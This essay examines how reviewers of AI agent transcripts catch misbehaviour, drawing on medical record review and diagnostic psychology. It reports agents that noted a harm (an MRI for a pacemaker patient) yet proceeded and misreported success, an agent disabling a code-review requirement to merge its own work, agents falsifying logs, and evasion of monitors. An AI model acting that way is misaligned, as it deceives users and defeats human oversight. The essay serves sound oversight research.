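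Slowing people down may not be enough. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for rare-target misses, including forced slower responses and searching in pairs. Only inserting short bursts of common targets with feedback increased detection, and it also increased false alarms. However, Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which a forced delay weakened the shift in threshold. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on 60 members of the public who searched for rare or common targets. If that explanation is right, describing could help because it is hard to write down what happened at step 31 while thinking about something else. But describing could also become so tedious that people's minds wander while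 they write.

The other half of premise 1 is that reviewers settle on a verdict early. Doctors can do this. In *Misleading one detail*, 51 hospital doctors each diagnosed ten written cases that contained one misleading detail. They were wrong in 90% of cases, compared with 30% when the researchers left the detail out. Warning the doctors about misleading information didn't help, but asking them to name the detail that had led them to their diagnosis and then diagnose the case again without it cut errors by nearly half.

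Transcripts also contain details like this. An agent's confident closing message or a low score from a monitor may lead a reviewer to assume that the work was honest, while knowing that a run ended badly makes the reviewer more likely to assume the opposite. So premise 1 is plausible. But the remedy that worked for the doctors was to examine the reasons for their first diagnosis after making it, and nobody asked them to delay judgment.

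### Can a reviewer settle later?

Premise 2 assumes that people can read about someone's conduct without judging it as they go. Hastie and Park (1986), in *The Relationship Between Memory and Judgment*, distinguished on-line judgements, which people form while the information is coming in, from memory-based judgements, which they form afterwards from what they can recall. When a judgement is memory-based, someone who remembers mostly bad facts will usually give a bad verdict. Hastie and Park found that on-line judgements usually had no such relation to recall, since people had reached the verdict before they tried to remember the facts.

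People's purpose in reading affects how they form judgements. In Lichtenstein's three experiments (*Impression Formation*, 1987), recall and judgement were strongly correlated among people who had read to understand the statements, but not among those who had read to form an impression of the person. McConnell, Sherman and Hamilton (1994) also found that instructions to form an impression led people to judge on-line, while instructions to check whether statements were comprehensible led them to judge from memory. When the instructions favoured neither, people judged on-line more often when reading about an individual than about a group.

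This gives premise 2 some support, because an instruction to describe a run is a lot like an instruction to read for understanding. But a transcript usually follows a single agent, and the reviewer knows from the start that they will have to give a verdict. Both make on-line judgement more likely, so the reviewer may already have a conclusion to defend when they write the description.

Judging while reading also has an advantage. Lichtenstein's participants recalled more when they had been forming an impression, perhaps because they were trying to fit the facts together. The two kinds of judgement also aren't entirely separate. *Memory strategies mediate the relationships between memory and judgment* (2009) reports a clear link between recall and judgement, even though participants had judged each item as they saw it. It attributes earlier studies' failure to find this link to their narrower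 measures of memory.

In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Lovallo and Sibony warn that people form impressions quickly, from little evidence, and revise them slowly. They recommend that decision-makers choose a handful of factors in advance, assess each one separately on the evidence, and discuss the overall decision only once every assessment is complete. They make an exception for a fact that decides the matter by itself, such as accounting fraud at a company one wants to buy.

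Their main evidence is an interview that Kahneman designed for the Israeli army in 1956. Interviewers had been giving recruits an overall rating, which predicted their later success poorly. Kahneman had them score six traits separately, including punctuality and sociability, and the average predicted performance better than an intuitive rating from an unstructured interview. An intuitive rating made after the six scores was also useful, and combining it with the scores predicted best.

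This is encouraging for describing first, but the new interview also fixed the questions, separated the traits and averaged the scores, so delaying judgement may explain little of the result. A score for sociability is also a small judgement rather than a description. For business decisions, the main example is a venture capital firm whose staff liked the method and said it saved time. The article adds that measurable effects will take years to assess.

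### When diagnosing first worked better

In *The Benefit of Diagnostic Hypotheses in Clinical Reasoning*, Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1999) tested something close to describing first and found that it did worse than starting with a diagnosis. Psychology undergraduates diagnosed electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. One group carefully listed the features of each recording and then used rules to reach a diagnosis. The other group tried to work out the diagnosis first and then looked for features that supported it.

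In the first experiment, the researchers took the ECG away once students in the features-first group had made their lists. That group got 41.9% right, compared with 61.3% for the diagnosis-first group. In the second experiment, the features-first group could keep the ECG and got 49.4% right, compared with 61.9%. Students who listed features first still did worse, but the gap shrank from 19.4 points to 12.5, which suggests that judging from their notes alone had lowered accuracy further.

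A likely reason is that a possible diagnosis tells people where to look. In the study of patient photographs, people reported more of the signs when the researchers suggested the correct diagnosis, because they became better at detecting the signs rather than more willing to say they saw something. But a wrong suggestion can also change what people see. LeBlanc, Dore and colleagues (2004) found that a suggested diagnosis strongly influenced which ECG features students identified, and that making the alternatives more prominent didn't reduce its influence.

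In transcript review, the equivalent of a possible diagnosis is a suspicion. A reviewer who wonders whether the agent tried to get around code review will look for changed settings, and has a good chance of finding that the agent switched a requirement off and on again. Without a suspicion, a reviewer who lists every action may record both changes, forty lines apart, and never connect them. Assuming that the agent is innocent is much less useful, because it gives the reviewer nothing to look for.

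Defenders of describing first have three good reasons to doubt that the ECG result carries over to transcripts. First, the students were choosing between diagnoses they had just learned, each with its typical features. There is no such list for agent misbehaviour, and a reviewer who checks only for familiar kinds will miss a new one. Second, the students had to name a condition, whereas a reviewer has to notice that one run in fifty has something wrong with it. Third, a reviewer can pursue a suspicion while writing the description, without having reached a verdict. But these reasons don't make the ECG result evidence for premise 2.

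Later work suggests combining feature listing with first impressions. In one experiment, novices who listed features first were 42% accurate and those who trusted their first impression were 41% accurate, while those explicitly told to do both reached 56%. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman (2011) also found that accuracy improved when people first considered what a case resembled and then applied the diagnostic rules. Their second study indicated that starting with the rules may make it harder to use resemblance afterwards.

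If the same holds for transcripts, reviewers should start with a hunch, then write the description, then give a verdict. This order keeps premise 2's benefit of looking at more but loses some of its benefit of settling later. The hunch may also stick, as Kahneman and his co-authors would expect. Reviewers could reduce that risk by writing the hunch as a question, such as "Did the agent get around review?", because a question commits them to less than a label does.

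Looking at more doesn't always improve accuracy, either. *A systematic review of eye-tracking technology in electrocardiogram interpretation research* found that experts spent less time on each ECG than novices and concentrated on the parts that mattered, yet were more accurate. Across the studies with usable figures, the median accuracy gap between experts and less experienced readers was about 35 percentage points. But experts know where on an ECG to look, whereas a harmful command can be anywhere in a transcript.

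Lists of things to check seem to help a little. According to *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists*, checklists of ECG components reduced errors by a small but consistent amount, and novices benefited more. There was no evidence that checklists for spotting one's own biases reduced errors. This gives modest support to the idea that describing makes people look at more, provided that a form tells them what to look at. The weakest part of the argument is the idea that describing makes people settle on a judgment later and that this helps.

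### Does the description keep what matters?

Describing something can make people worse at recognising it. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a video of a bank robbery and had some of them describe the robber's face while others did an unrelated task. The describers were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick the robber out of a line-up. They called this verbal overshadowing. In 2014, dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment with methods fixed in advance. Writing the description straight after the video lowered correct identifications by 4 points, compared with 16 points when people wrote it 20 minutes later, shortly before the line-up.

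The effect is real, but it probably matters little for transcripts. The witnesses had to describe a face, which is hard to put into words, and they couldn't look at the robber again. A transcript is already mostly words, and the reviewer can reopen it. Reviewers of screenshots have more reason to worry, as does anyone who has to judge from the description alone. The ECG experiments also suggest keeping the original available.

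Leaving things out is a more serious problem for premise 3, because a fact may not seem worth recording until it is combined with another. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 office tasks built around this difficulty, for agents that operate ordinary software by clicking and typing. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. According to the session page, the hot tub is at 40 °C, but her client record shows that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Each page is harmless by itself, and none mentions a conflict.

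To check that the harm lay in the combination, two annotators judged a sample of the tasks without knowing which versions were harmful. They first judged 216 single pages, each shown with only the instruction and the date. For pages that appeared only in harmful versions, they found that the page alone revealed a risk in 2 of 144 judgements. They then judged 108 whole tasks, and their answers matched the intended label in 211 of the 212 cases where they reached a decision.

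This result both helps and hurts the case for describing. Two details that are 200 messages apart in a transcript may be three lines apart in a good description, where a conflict between them is much easier to see. But the describer has to write both down before knowing that they conflict. For example, "Opened the page for the spa session" is true and neutral, but it omits the temperature.

One annotator may have found a way around this. Of the 72 single pages that appeared only in harmful versions, this annotator marked 20 "unsure", typically because the item would be dangerous for some people. One example is a musical card with a coin-cell battery, for a recipient whose age the page doesn't give. A reader can sometimes tell that a detail might matter before knowing whether it does, so a form can ask for the properties of whatever the agent bought, booked or sent, and for any relevant facts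 about the recipient that are missing.

Even a complete list leaves some of the work to the judge. In some SEAM tasks, no single item breaks a limit but the total does, so the judge has to add the items up. In others, the record contains several versions of a booking, and the judge has to work out which one is in force.

Reviewers of real transcripts are unlikely to match the annotators' near-perfect score on whole tasks. Each task had only a few kinds of page, two-thirds of the versions were harmful, and the annotators were specifically told to look for risks to people. They had also seen the individual pages beforehand, which may have helped. The audit does establish that people can combine such facts when they have them all at hand. Premise 3 therefore depends on whether the form asks for enough detail and whether reviewers supply it as carefully at step 300 as at step 3.

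### Describing accurately and then excusing

A reviewer can follow the rule, write "the agent switched off the review requirement, merged its own work and switched the requirement back on", and still mark the run as safe. The reviewer may think that the user was in a hurry, that the code was fine or that engineers do this all the time. In Kundel and Nodine's work, almost half of the misses were decision errors like this one. If the share is the same in transcript review, better descriptions would not prevent almost half of the misses.

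AI agents do something similar in SEAM. One version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote down the conflict in 81–87% of the runs in which it went on to cause the harm. One agent noted that an MRI scan was dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, and then confirmed the booking. Agents that did this typically reported success without telling the user about the problem. So a correct written account doesn't guarantee a correct decision, at least for a model that has a task to finish. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never carried out the harm in the main tests, although it also left about a fifth of the harmless tasks undone. AI monitors, whose only task is to judge, also sometimes notice misconduct and then excuse it.

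The best reply is that reviewers aren't trying to finish the agent's task. Zhou and colleagues showed models the pages from each task and asked whether to proceed or stop. With reasoning switched on, the models answered "stop" for 90–97% of the harmful tasks and 9–15% of the harmless ones. When the same models were acting as agents, they carried out 18–51% of the harms. The models could usually tell which tasks were harmful, and they used that knowledge much better when judging was their only job. Judging is already a human reviewer's only job, although a reviewer with forty more transcripts to read that day also has something to finish.

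Having the facts in view when deciding may also help. In another test, Zhou and colleagues stopped agents just before the final click and asked whether the action should go ahead. The agents answered "stop" in 29–45% of harmful tasks when the crucial fact about the person was on the current page, but in only 2–14% when they had read it several screens earlier, in an email. A description placed next to the verdict box would keep the early facts in front of the reviewer. The test involved models, and people may forget less or differently, but it is the most specific reason so far to think that writing a description could change the verdict as well as the record.

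Finally, an accurate description makes a bad excuse easier to catch. If a reviewer marks a run "safe" without describing it, a supervisor has to reread the transcript to find what the reviewer overlooked. With a description, the supervisor can see within a minute that the reviewer knew about the review requirement and passed the run anyway. An organisation can also have someone other than the describer give the verdict, or compute it from the factual answers. Either approach tends to make verdicts stricter.

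But stricter review isn't always better, because some excuses are correct, as one for the copy to Voss might be. Premise 4 therefore has to mean that reviewers flag the facts that break the policy and pass the ones that don't. To do that, they need a clear policy and sometimes information from outside the transcript.

### What the argument predicts

If the argument is right, describing first should raise d′, not just offset the caution that comes with rare targets. The benefit should also depend on the kind of misbehaviour. It should be largest for acts that are plain to anyone who reads the right line, such as an extra recipient, and for conflicts between distant steps when the form asks for the details involved. It should be small for code the reviewer can't interpret and for acts that reviewers notice but consider acceptable. If describing helped equally with all of these, the cause would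 probably be something other than the four premises, such as the extra time it takes.

With descriptions, researchers can also sort the misses without an eye tracker. If a reviewer passed a harmful transcript and the description omits the decisive fact, the reviewer either never looked at that fact, failed to recognise it or chose not to record it. If the description includes the fact, the reviewer dismissed it. Premise 3 predicts few misses of the first kind, and premise 4 predicts few of the second. A better form would help with missing facts, while a clearer policy or a second judge would help with dismissed ones.

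If reviewers make mistakes partly because they settle on a verdict too early, describing first should help most when something in the transcript or the alert suggests the wrong verdict. Researchers could attach a misleadingly low monitor score to some harmful transcripts and see whether it sways reviewers who describe first less than those who don't. If it sways both groups equally, describing first isn't making reviewers settle on a verdict later.

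The most demanding prediction is that reviewers who fill in a detailed form before giving any verdict will outperform reviewers who give a provisional verdict, fill in the same form and then give a final verdict. The ECG experiments suggest that the second group might do as well or better. If so, the form would be worth keeping without the rule about order.

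## Medical record review: narrative comments, scores and checklists

Hospitals have far more experience than AI companies in searching long records for unreported problems. Their reviewers mainly look for adverse events, which are harms caused by a patient's care rather than by the illness. A pressure sore that develops on the ward is a common example. Electronic systems now do some of this searching, but reading past records is still the gold standard in research, according to *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* (Griffey, Adler and colleagues, 2026).

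A reviewer has to work out what happened to the patient, whether care caused it and, usually, whether better care would have prevented it. Reviewers can often establish what happened from the record, but they have to use judgement to decide cause and preventability. Studies of medical review can therefore show how often reviewers who agree on what happened also agree on whether care caused it and whether it was preventable.

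### Expert judgement and fixed criteria

In implicit review, a clinician reads the record and judges the care by their own professional standards. They can pick up problems that nobody thought to put on a list, but the result depends on who is reading. In explicit review, the reviewer checks the record against fixed criteria, such as whether staff carried out a particular test. Hutchinson, Coster and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of case note review methods for evaluating quality and safety*, point out that explicit reviewers only find and record specific items, without judging the care. The judgement happens earlier, when experts choose the criteria.

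Fixed criteria can miss what the experts didn't foresee. Hutchinson and colleagues cite a study of stroke care in which "do not resuscitate" orders turned out to affect which patients survived. The stroke researchers thought only expert readers would have noticed this.

Structured implicit review is a compromise in which reviewers apply their own standards, but under set headings or in answer to set questions. A version from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, has closed questions, such as whether the length of stay was appropriate. Reviewers judge each one by choosing from four answers, ranging from "definitely yes" to "definitely no". The British versions add written comments.

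Hutchinson and colleagues had 38 reviewers in nine English hospitals apply both approaches to 684 records of patients with chronic lung disease or heart failure. The reviewers were doctors, nurses and other clinical staff, and audit staff without clinical training. They first did a structured implicit review with comments and scores, then checked the same record against about 35 fixed criteria. Reviewers agreed more on the criteria, as measured by the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from the records rather than the reviewers. Among reviewers of the same profession, it was 0.46–0.52 for the implicit scores and 0.61–0.88 for the criteria. When reviewers came from different professions, agreement on the overall quality of care fell to 0.24–0.43.

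Reviewers can agree more easily on whether a test appears in the record than on whether the care was good, so this result doesn't mean that criteria find more harm. The written comments are more informative about describing before judging. Audit staff mainly reported facts from the notes, nurses mostly described the process of care with some implied criticism, and doctors judged more openly. Hutchinson and colleagues considered the doctors' information the most valuable. People without the expertise to judge may naturally write neutral descriptions, but may not know which facts are worth including.

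### Searching in two stages

Reading every record closely takes too many expert hours, so most large studies of hospital harm have used less expensive reviewers for the first reading. The best-known procedure comes from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which began in New York in 1984. *Design of a retrospective patient record study* (Zegers, de Bruijne and colleagues, 2007) reports that this procedure has become the benchmark for national studies. Hospitals tracking their own rates of harm more often use the Global Trigger Tool, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement. A 2025 review, *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients*, found that 75% of the studies it covered used this tool and 15% used the Harvard method.

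Both methods start with clues that harm may have occurred. Unbeck, Schildmeijer and colleagues set out the usual steps in *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology* (2013).

| Step | Harvard method | Global Trigger Tool |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | Usually one nurse, who reads the whole record without a time limit | Two reviewers, usually nurses, who work separately and read only the relevant parts, for at most 20 minutes |
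| Clues | 18 broad criteria, such as an unplanned return to the operating room | 54 mostly narrow triggers, such as a dose of a drug that reverses opioid overdoses |
| First written account | The criteria found, a description of the possible event and a short summary of the stay | The triggers found, a description of the possible event and a severity category |
| Decision | Usually two physicians, who examine the record independently and rate cause, severity and preventability | The two reviewers reach a consensus, and a physician who usually hasn't read the record confirms it |

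The Harvard method comes fairly close to describing before judging. The nurse records and summarises without assessing the care, and the physician then judges it with the original record still available. However, the nurse describes only what might be an adverse event. If the nurse finds no clue to one, no physician sees the record, and the nurse's summary cannot reveal anything the nurse missed.

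The physicians' verdicts also depend on an arbitrary cutoff. They usually rate the evidence that care caused the harm on a six-point scale. *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events* (De Vries, Ramrattan and colleagues, 2008) compared eight studies covering 74,485 records. Some studies counted an adverse event at a rating of 2 or more, where 2 means only slight evidence that care was responsible, while others required at least 4. One study could therefore report more harm than another simply because it used a lower cutoff.

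Unbeck and colleagues tried both methods on the same 350 orthopaedic admissions at a Swedish university hospital. Each method had its own team of one nurse and two physicians, and both teams used the same definition of an adverse event. The Harvard team found 151 events and the trigger team found 99. The physicians on each team then looked at the events only the other team had found. This raised the totals to 155 and 137, out of the 160 events the study counted.

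The trigger team accepted most of the events it had missed once someone pointed them out. This suggests that it had overlooked events more often than it had considered and dismissed them. A fuller description might help with overlooked events. But it may be harder to reject an event that colleagues have already counted. Some of the gap also came from definitions, because the trigger team had decided beforehand that a drip leaking into the surrounding tissue usually didn't count.

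The Harvard nurse spent a median of three minutes on each record, compared with eight for the nurse who looked for triggers. This is some evidence that reading everything doesn't have to be slow, although half of the patients had stayed four days or less, so their records were short. The comparison can't show that the Harvard method is better, because the Harvard nurse knew orthopaedics and the hospital's computer system, while the nurse on the trigger team was new to that system.

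Triggers can miss serious harm. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, Klopotowska, Wierenga and colleagues (2013) used triggers as an aid but had experts review all 250 patients, with or without a trigger. They found 118 harms from drugs, of which only 43 were related to a trigger. The experts rated 35 of the other 75 as serious. Had they read only the records with triggers, they would have missed much of the harm, as an AI company might if its reviewers read only the transcripts a monitor flags.

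### Comments first, then a score

*Mortality case note review use for hospital care quality improvement* (Te, 2021) explains that hospitals in the United Kingdom must review case notes to check the quality of their care. The National Mortality Case Record Review Programme developed a standard procedure, structured judgement review, for reviewing hospital deaths in England and Scotland. The reviewer divides the patient's stay into phases, such as the first 24 hours, ongoing care, any procedure and end-of-life care. For each phase that applies, the reviewer writes comments on the quality of care and gives it a score, then does the same for the care overall.

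The written comments accompany a score and explain it, but they are supposed to be judgements, so this is not describing before judging. Hutchinson, Coster and colleagues (2013), in *A structured judgement method to enhance mortality case note review*, tested an early version of the method with 40 physicians, who reviewed 1,566 case notes in 20 English hospitals. The physicians commented on three phases of care and on care overall, and scored each from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 6 (very best care). Their training repeatedly encouraged them to state their judgements openly.

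Hutchinson and colleagues analysed the comments on the 119 patients who had died and classed 599 of 724 (83%) as explicit judgements, meaning that the reviewer openly stated a view, not that they used fixed criteria. One physician, for example, called a drug dose "pitiful". The researchers left plain descriptions of the patient or the notes out of the count because they were interested only in judgements. The 83% therefore shows that physicians will write down verdicts when asked to, but it is little evidence of whether they would write neutral accounts.

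A physician who writes "extremely poor management" has already judged the care before scoring it 1. If writing comments first improves the scores, it is probably because physicians have to justify their scores, not because they postpone judgement.

However, some of the remaining comments were close to good descriptions. One physician wrote "No ABGs and patient was tachypnoeic and hypoxic", meaning that nobody had measured the patient's blood gases even though the patient was breathing fast and short of oxygen. Another reader could check this and see why it matters. Hutchinson and colleagues classed it as an implied judgement and suggested more training so that reviewers would make such judgements explicit. Training reviewers to describe before judging would instead teach them to leave explicit judgements out at first.

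The physicians used implied judgements more often when care was bad. Explicit judgements made up 68% of the comments on patients whose overall care scored 1 to 3, but 88% for those whose care scored 4 to 6. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have thought the missing test was obviously a failing, or may have felt uncomfortable criticising very poor care. The physicians were all reviewing care at their own hospitals, so discomfort is plausible. A factual description could make it easier for an employee to report a colleague's mistake, but it could also let them avoid calling it a mistake.

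Dividing the stay into phases seems to help reviewers find subtle problems more than the tone of the comments does. Comments on phases were generally more detailed than comments on care overall. Of 12 badly rated cases in which the main concern was poor management, only one centered on a single major event. The others usually involved several smaller failures that added up. A reviewer who writes only an overall impression could easily leave some of these out.

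The scores mostly matched the comments. Patients whose care scored 1 had about four negative comments for every positive one, while those whose care scored 6 had about 21 positive comments for every negative one. The same physician wrote the comments and chose the score, so this tests consistency, not accuracy. In one of the exceptions, a patient's overall care scored 3, which means a single significant shortcoming with no potential for harm, but the comments included an inappropriate decision by nurses to withhold medicines, a treatment plan that staff failed to step up until the patient was in severe respiratory failure, and a late decision about resuscitation. Because the physician had written these reasons down, Hutchinson and colleagues could question the score, and they thought a 2 might have been fairer.

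### The same facts, different verdicts

If reviewers disagreed mainly because they had noticed different facts, they should agree more when given the same description. Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012) came close to testing this in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*. Research staff prepared 319 case reports, each giving the diagnoses, treatment and outcome of a patient who had done badly after leaving hospital. Thirty trained physicians read the same reports and rated whether medical care had caused the bad outcome.

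All 30 physicians agreed that seven cases were not adverse events. The closest they came to unanimously calling a case an adverse event was 28 out of 30. The median kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.26. Individual physicians called between 7% and 68% of cases adverse events, and neither their experience nor their attitudes to patient safety explained the variation.

Much of this was a difference in threshold. There was no answer key, so Forster and colleagues estimated each physician's accuracy with a statistical model that infers the likely truth from the pattern of ratings. One physician flagged 13% of cases, with an estimated hit rate of 27% and a false alarm rate of 2%. Another flagged 68%, with estimated rates of 91% and 49%. These figures give a d′ of about 1.5 for the first physician and 1.4 for the second, so the two told the cases apart about equally well. Some physicians were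 also better at telling cases apart. One had an estimated hit rate of 83% and a false alarm rate of 6%, which gives a d′ of about 2.5.

This is evidence against the idea that a good description leads to the right verdict. The reports may have omitted details that each physician filled in differently, and they weren't entirely neutral because they included what the patient had been told about the cause. But a transcript reviewer's description will have the same faults. Two people who read that an agent copied an unknown address into an email could still disagree about whether to flag it, and a longer description wouldn't necessarily resolve the disagreement.

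Klopotowska and colleagues tried to make the whole process more reliable. Research nurses and pharmacy students first filled in a form for each patient, with laboratory results, procedures and symptoms in chronological order, and listed the patient's medicines. A senior physician and a senior pharmacist then used the form as a guide to the full record. They looked for harm separately, then met to agree on a verdict. This resembles describing before judging, with different people doing the describing and the judging, although the form also contained the triggers.

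The researchers later had another physician and pharmacist repeat the process for 25 patients. Kappa between the two pairs was 0.24 for whether a drug harm had occurred, 0.19 for how certain it was that the drug caused the harm, and 0.38 for whether the harm was preventable. It was 0.85 for severity. These figures are rough because there were only 25 patients, and the plausible range for occurrence runs from slightly below 0 to 0.53. The two pairs agreed on 29 events and disagreed on 15, which looks better than a kappa of 0.24. Still, an orderly account of each patient's stay didn't produce reliable verdicts.

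To explain why the experts agreed so well on severity, Klopotowska and colleagues point out that the experts used a published scale with defined grades for different kinds of harm. Severity may also be easier to judge from the record, which shows how ill the patient became but often can't show what would have happened without the drug. Both explanations suggest that reviewers need a clear standard as well as a clear description.

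*Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* (Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues, 2018) describes a Dutch hospital committee that judged 50 records of deceased patients a second time, without access to its earlier verdicts. Agreement between the two rounds (kappa) was 0.64 on whether an adverse event had occurred, but 0.32 on whether it was potentially preventable. The committee judged 17 of 25 events preventable the first time and 11 of 28 the second. In the 19 cases that a different specialist examined and presented the second time, kappa was 0.66 for occurrence and only 0.03 for preventability. Klein and colleagues suspect that the main problem was the lack of a clear definition of "preventable".

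The committee's 0.64 for occurrence measures its agreement with itself, so it isn't directly comparable to the much lower 0.24 for drug harms. When the original physician and pharmacist in the drug study repeated their own work a year later, their kappa was 0.74. People who have worked together can settle into consistent habits that other experts don't share. But agreement between different reviewers isn't always poor. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a systematic review of the Global Trigger Tool in which the average kappa across studies was 0.65.

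Letting reviewers discuss cases seems to improve agreement only slightly. Klein and colleagues cite an earlier study in which kappa rose from 0.36 to 0.40 after discussion. For a planned review of 4,000 records, described in *Two-epoch cross-sectional case record review protocol comparing quality of care*, Bion, Aldridge and colleagues (2017) told the 80 reviewers not to discuss cases with one another. The researchers planned to compare the reviewers after each had reviewed ten records, to find unusually harsh "hawks" and lenient "doves". Two reviewers would independently assess 800 records. Te later examined the reviewers' attitudes and backgrounds in this project and found that much of the variation in their judgements remained unexplained.

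Inconsistent verdicts matter most when the problem is rare. For *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (2015), 67 experienced doctors reviewed deaths in English hospitals. They had training, written guidance and a structured form, and they discussed with an expert every death that seemed at all avoidable. They judged 3.6% of 3,400 deaths avoidable, but Bion and colleagues report that the figure falls below 1% after adjusting for inconsistency between reviewers. The expert discussions could remove false alarms but couldn't catch an avoidable death that the first doctor had missed. Transcript review has the same weakness if a second person checks only what the first one flags.

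### Nobody has isolated the written account

None of these studies shows whether writing an account before the verdict makes reviewers catch more harm. A test would have to give comparable reviewers the same records and change only whether, or when, they wrote the account. In the 2010 comparison by Hutchinson and colleagues, every reviewer wrote comments before scoring, and the implicit review always came before the criteria-based review. The Swedish comparison changed the clues, the way of reading and the team together. In the Dutch drug study, every patient had a form, so there were no patients without one for comparison.

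Imperial College London planned a randomised trial, the *Avoidable Mortality Case Note Review Trial* (NCT01998191), to compare explicit with implicit review of deaths in three English hospital trusts. Physicians and nurses would work alone or in mixed teams. In explicit review, they would search the record for triggers and answer detailed follow-up questions. In implicit review, they would read the whole record and judge it as experts. The teams would then swap methods. The registry lists the trial's status as unknown, and no results appear to have been published.

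Even a completed trial would not settle the question. The two methods differ in how much reviewers read, what they look for and which questions they answer, and reviewers using either method would fill in a data form. If the triggers and questions found more avoidable deaths, any of these differences could be the reason.

The medical studies also rarely have an answer key, so a team that finds more events may just have a lower threshold for what counts as one. Researchers can plant misbehaviour in transcripts to create test cases, but doctors can't ethically harm patients for that purpose, though they could add harm to an invented record.

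### From patient records to agent transcripts

Dividing the record into phases is the easiest part to borrow. A reviewer could describe how the agent set up its work, what it changed and what it told the user at the end, and give each phase a provisional score only after describing it. This would make it harder to judge the whole run by a confident closing message. But hospital phases follow a familiar course of care, while an agent can switch between planning, editing and reporting hundreds of times, so the organisation would probably have to divide a long transcript by task or by number of steps.

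A bigger difference is that doctors and nurses write the notes that reviewers later use to judge them. If nobody wrote down that a patient was in pain, the reviewer may never know. For this reason, reviewers in the 2010 study also scored the quality of each record. In the 2013 study by Hutchinson and colleagues, 15 poorly rated deaths had a clear written justification. In two of these cases, the records were so bad that the reviewers considered the record-keeping a threat to the patient.

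An agent's transcript is usually more complete than a medical record, because software logs the tool calls and their results automatically. But the agent writes its own messages and any visible reasoning, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident sometimes falsified what looked like a plain log. Reviewers should therefore describe the logged actions separately from the agent's account of them, as in "The tool confirmed two recipients. The agent wrote that it had sent the report to Marsh." They should also note where the log has gaps.

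Hospital triggers work because most harm is accidental and leaves traces in ordinary care. Staff who cause bleeding will usually order a transfusion, which appears in the notes. An agent trying to avoid detection has a reason to avoid leaving a similar trace or to disguise it as routine work. Fixed lists of suspicious signs will therefore probably work no better in transcripts than triggers do in hospitals.

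Omissions are hard to notice in both fields. Of the 83 preventable harms that Klopotowska and colleagues found, 19 involved too little treatment. For example, some patients taking opioids became constipated because nobody had prescribed a laxative. A chronological list of what staff did would not mention the missing laxative. The experts could notice its absence because they knew from treatment guidelines what to expect. Someone reviewing an agent would also need a list of required steps, such as asking for approval or running the tests, to describe which ones the agent skipped.

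Reviewers may agree more often about transcripts than they do about medical causation. Medical reviewers often disagree about whether the treatment or the disease caused the harm, whereas a tool call normally shows that the agent itself sent the email or deleted the file. Whether the agent was allowed to do it may still be unclear, but an organisation can write a more precise rule about email recipients than a hospital can write about preventable deaths.

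In the Swedish study, however, 30% of admissions contained at least one adverse event, while an agent seriously evaded review in only about 2% of Transluce's coding sessions. Rare targets are therefore much less of a problem for medical reviewers, and many of their records take only a few minutes to read.

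## Hindsight, and keeping facts apart from analysis in investigations

Most medical reviewers know how the patient fared before they judge the care. Transcript reviewers often have similar knowledge, because an alert, a user's complaint or a failed deployment may have prompted them to open the transcript. This knowledge can distort a review in two ways. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable than it was. Outcome bias makes a decision seem better or worse because of how it turned out, even when the reviewer correctly judges how likely that outcome was.

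Suppose an agent deletes a folder of old log files, and another team turns out to need them. A reviewer with hindsight bias thinks the agent should have foreseen this. A reviewer with outcome bias may accept that the risk was small, but still rates the deletion as more careless than an identical one that caused no trouble.

### Knowing how it ended

The best-known experiments on hindsight come from Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975. Students in Israel read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as a war between British and Gurkha forces that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some read only the passage. Others also read a final sentence stating which outcome had occurred, and for most of them this sentence was false. In one group, students who had read no outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 34%,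 while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In all of them, the average probability of an outcome was higher among students who had read that it occurred, by a mean of 10.8 percentage points.

The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage, and these ratings bear more directly on descriptions. One fact was that the British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance 5.8 out of 7, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Knowing how a run ended may likewise change which facts a reviewer writes down, even if all of them are true.

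Trying to ignore the outcome barely helped. When Fischhoff asked 80 other students to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely. The students seemed either unaware of how much knowing the outcome had affected them or unable to undo the effect.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists three attempts to repeat these experiments and classes two as failures, including one from 2025. The successful attempt, from 2021, repeated the experiment on ignoring the outcome, with 890 participants. The exact size of Fischhoff's effect is therefore uncertain, and experiments with professional reviewers are a better guide to practice.

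To isolate outcome bias, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told people the odds. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose an operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life, but that killed 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a replication with 692 people, in which outcomes again affected how people rated the decisions.

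The students might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man who passed up a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300 got an average rating of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30. In the first experiment, Baron and Hershey had asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but they were biased too.

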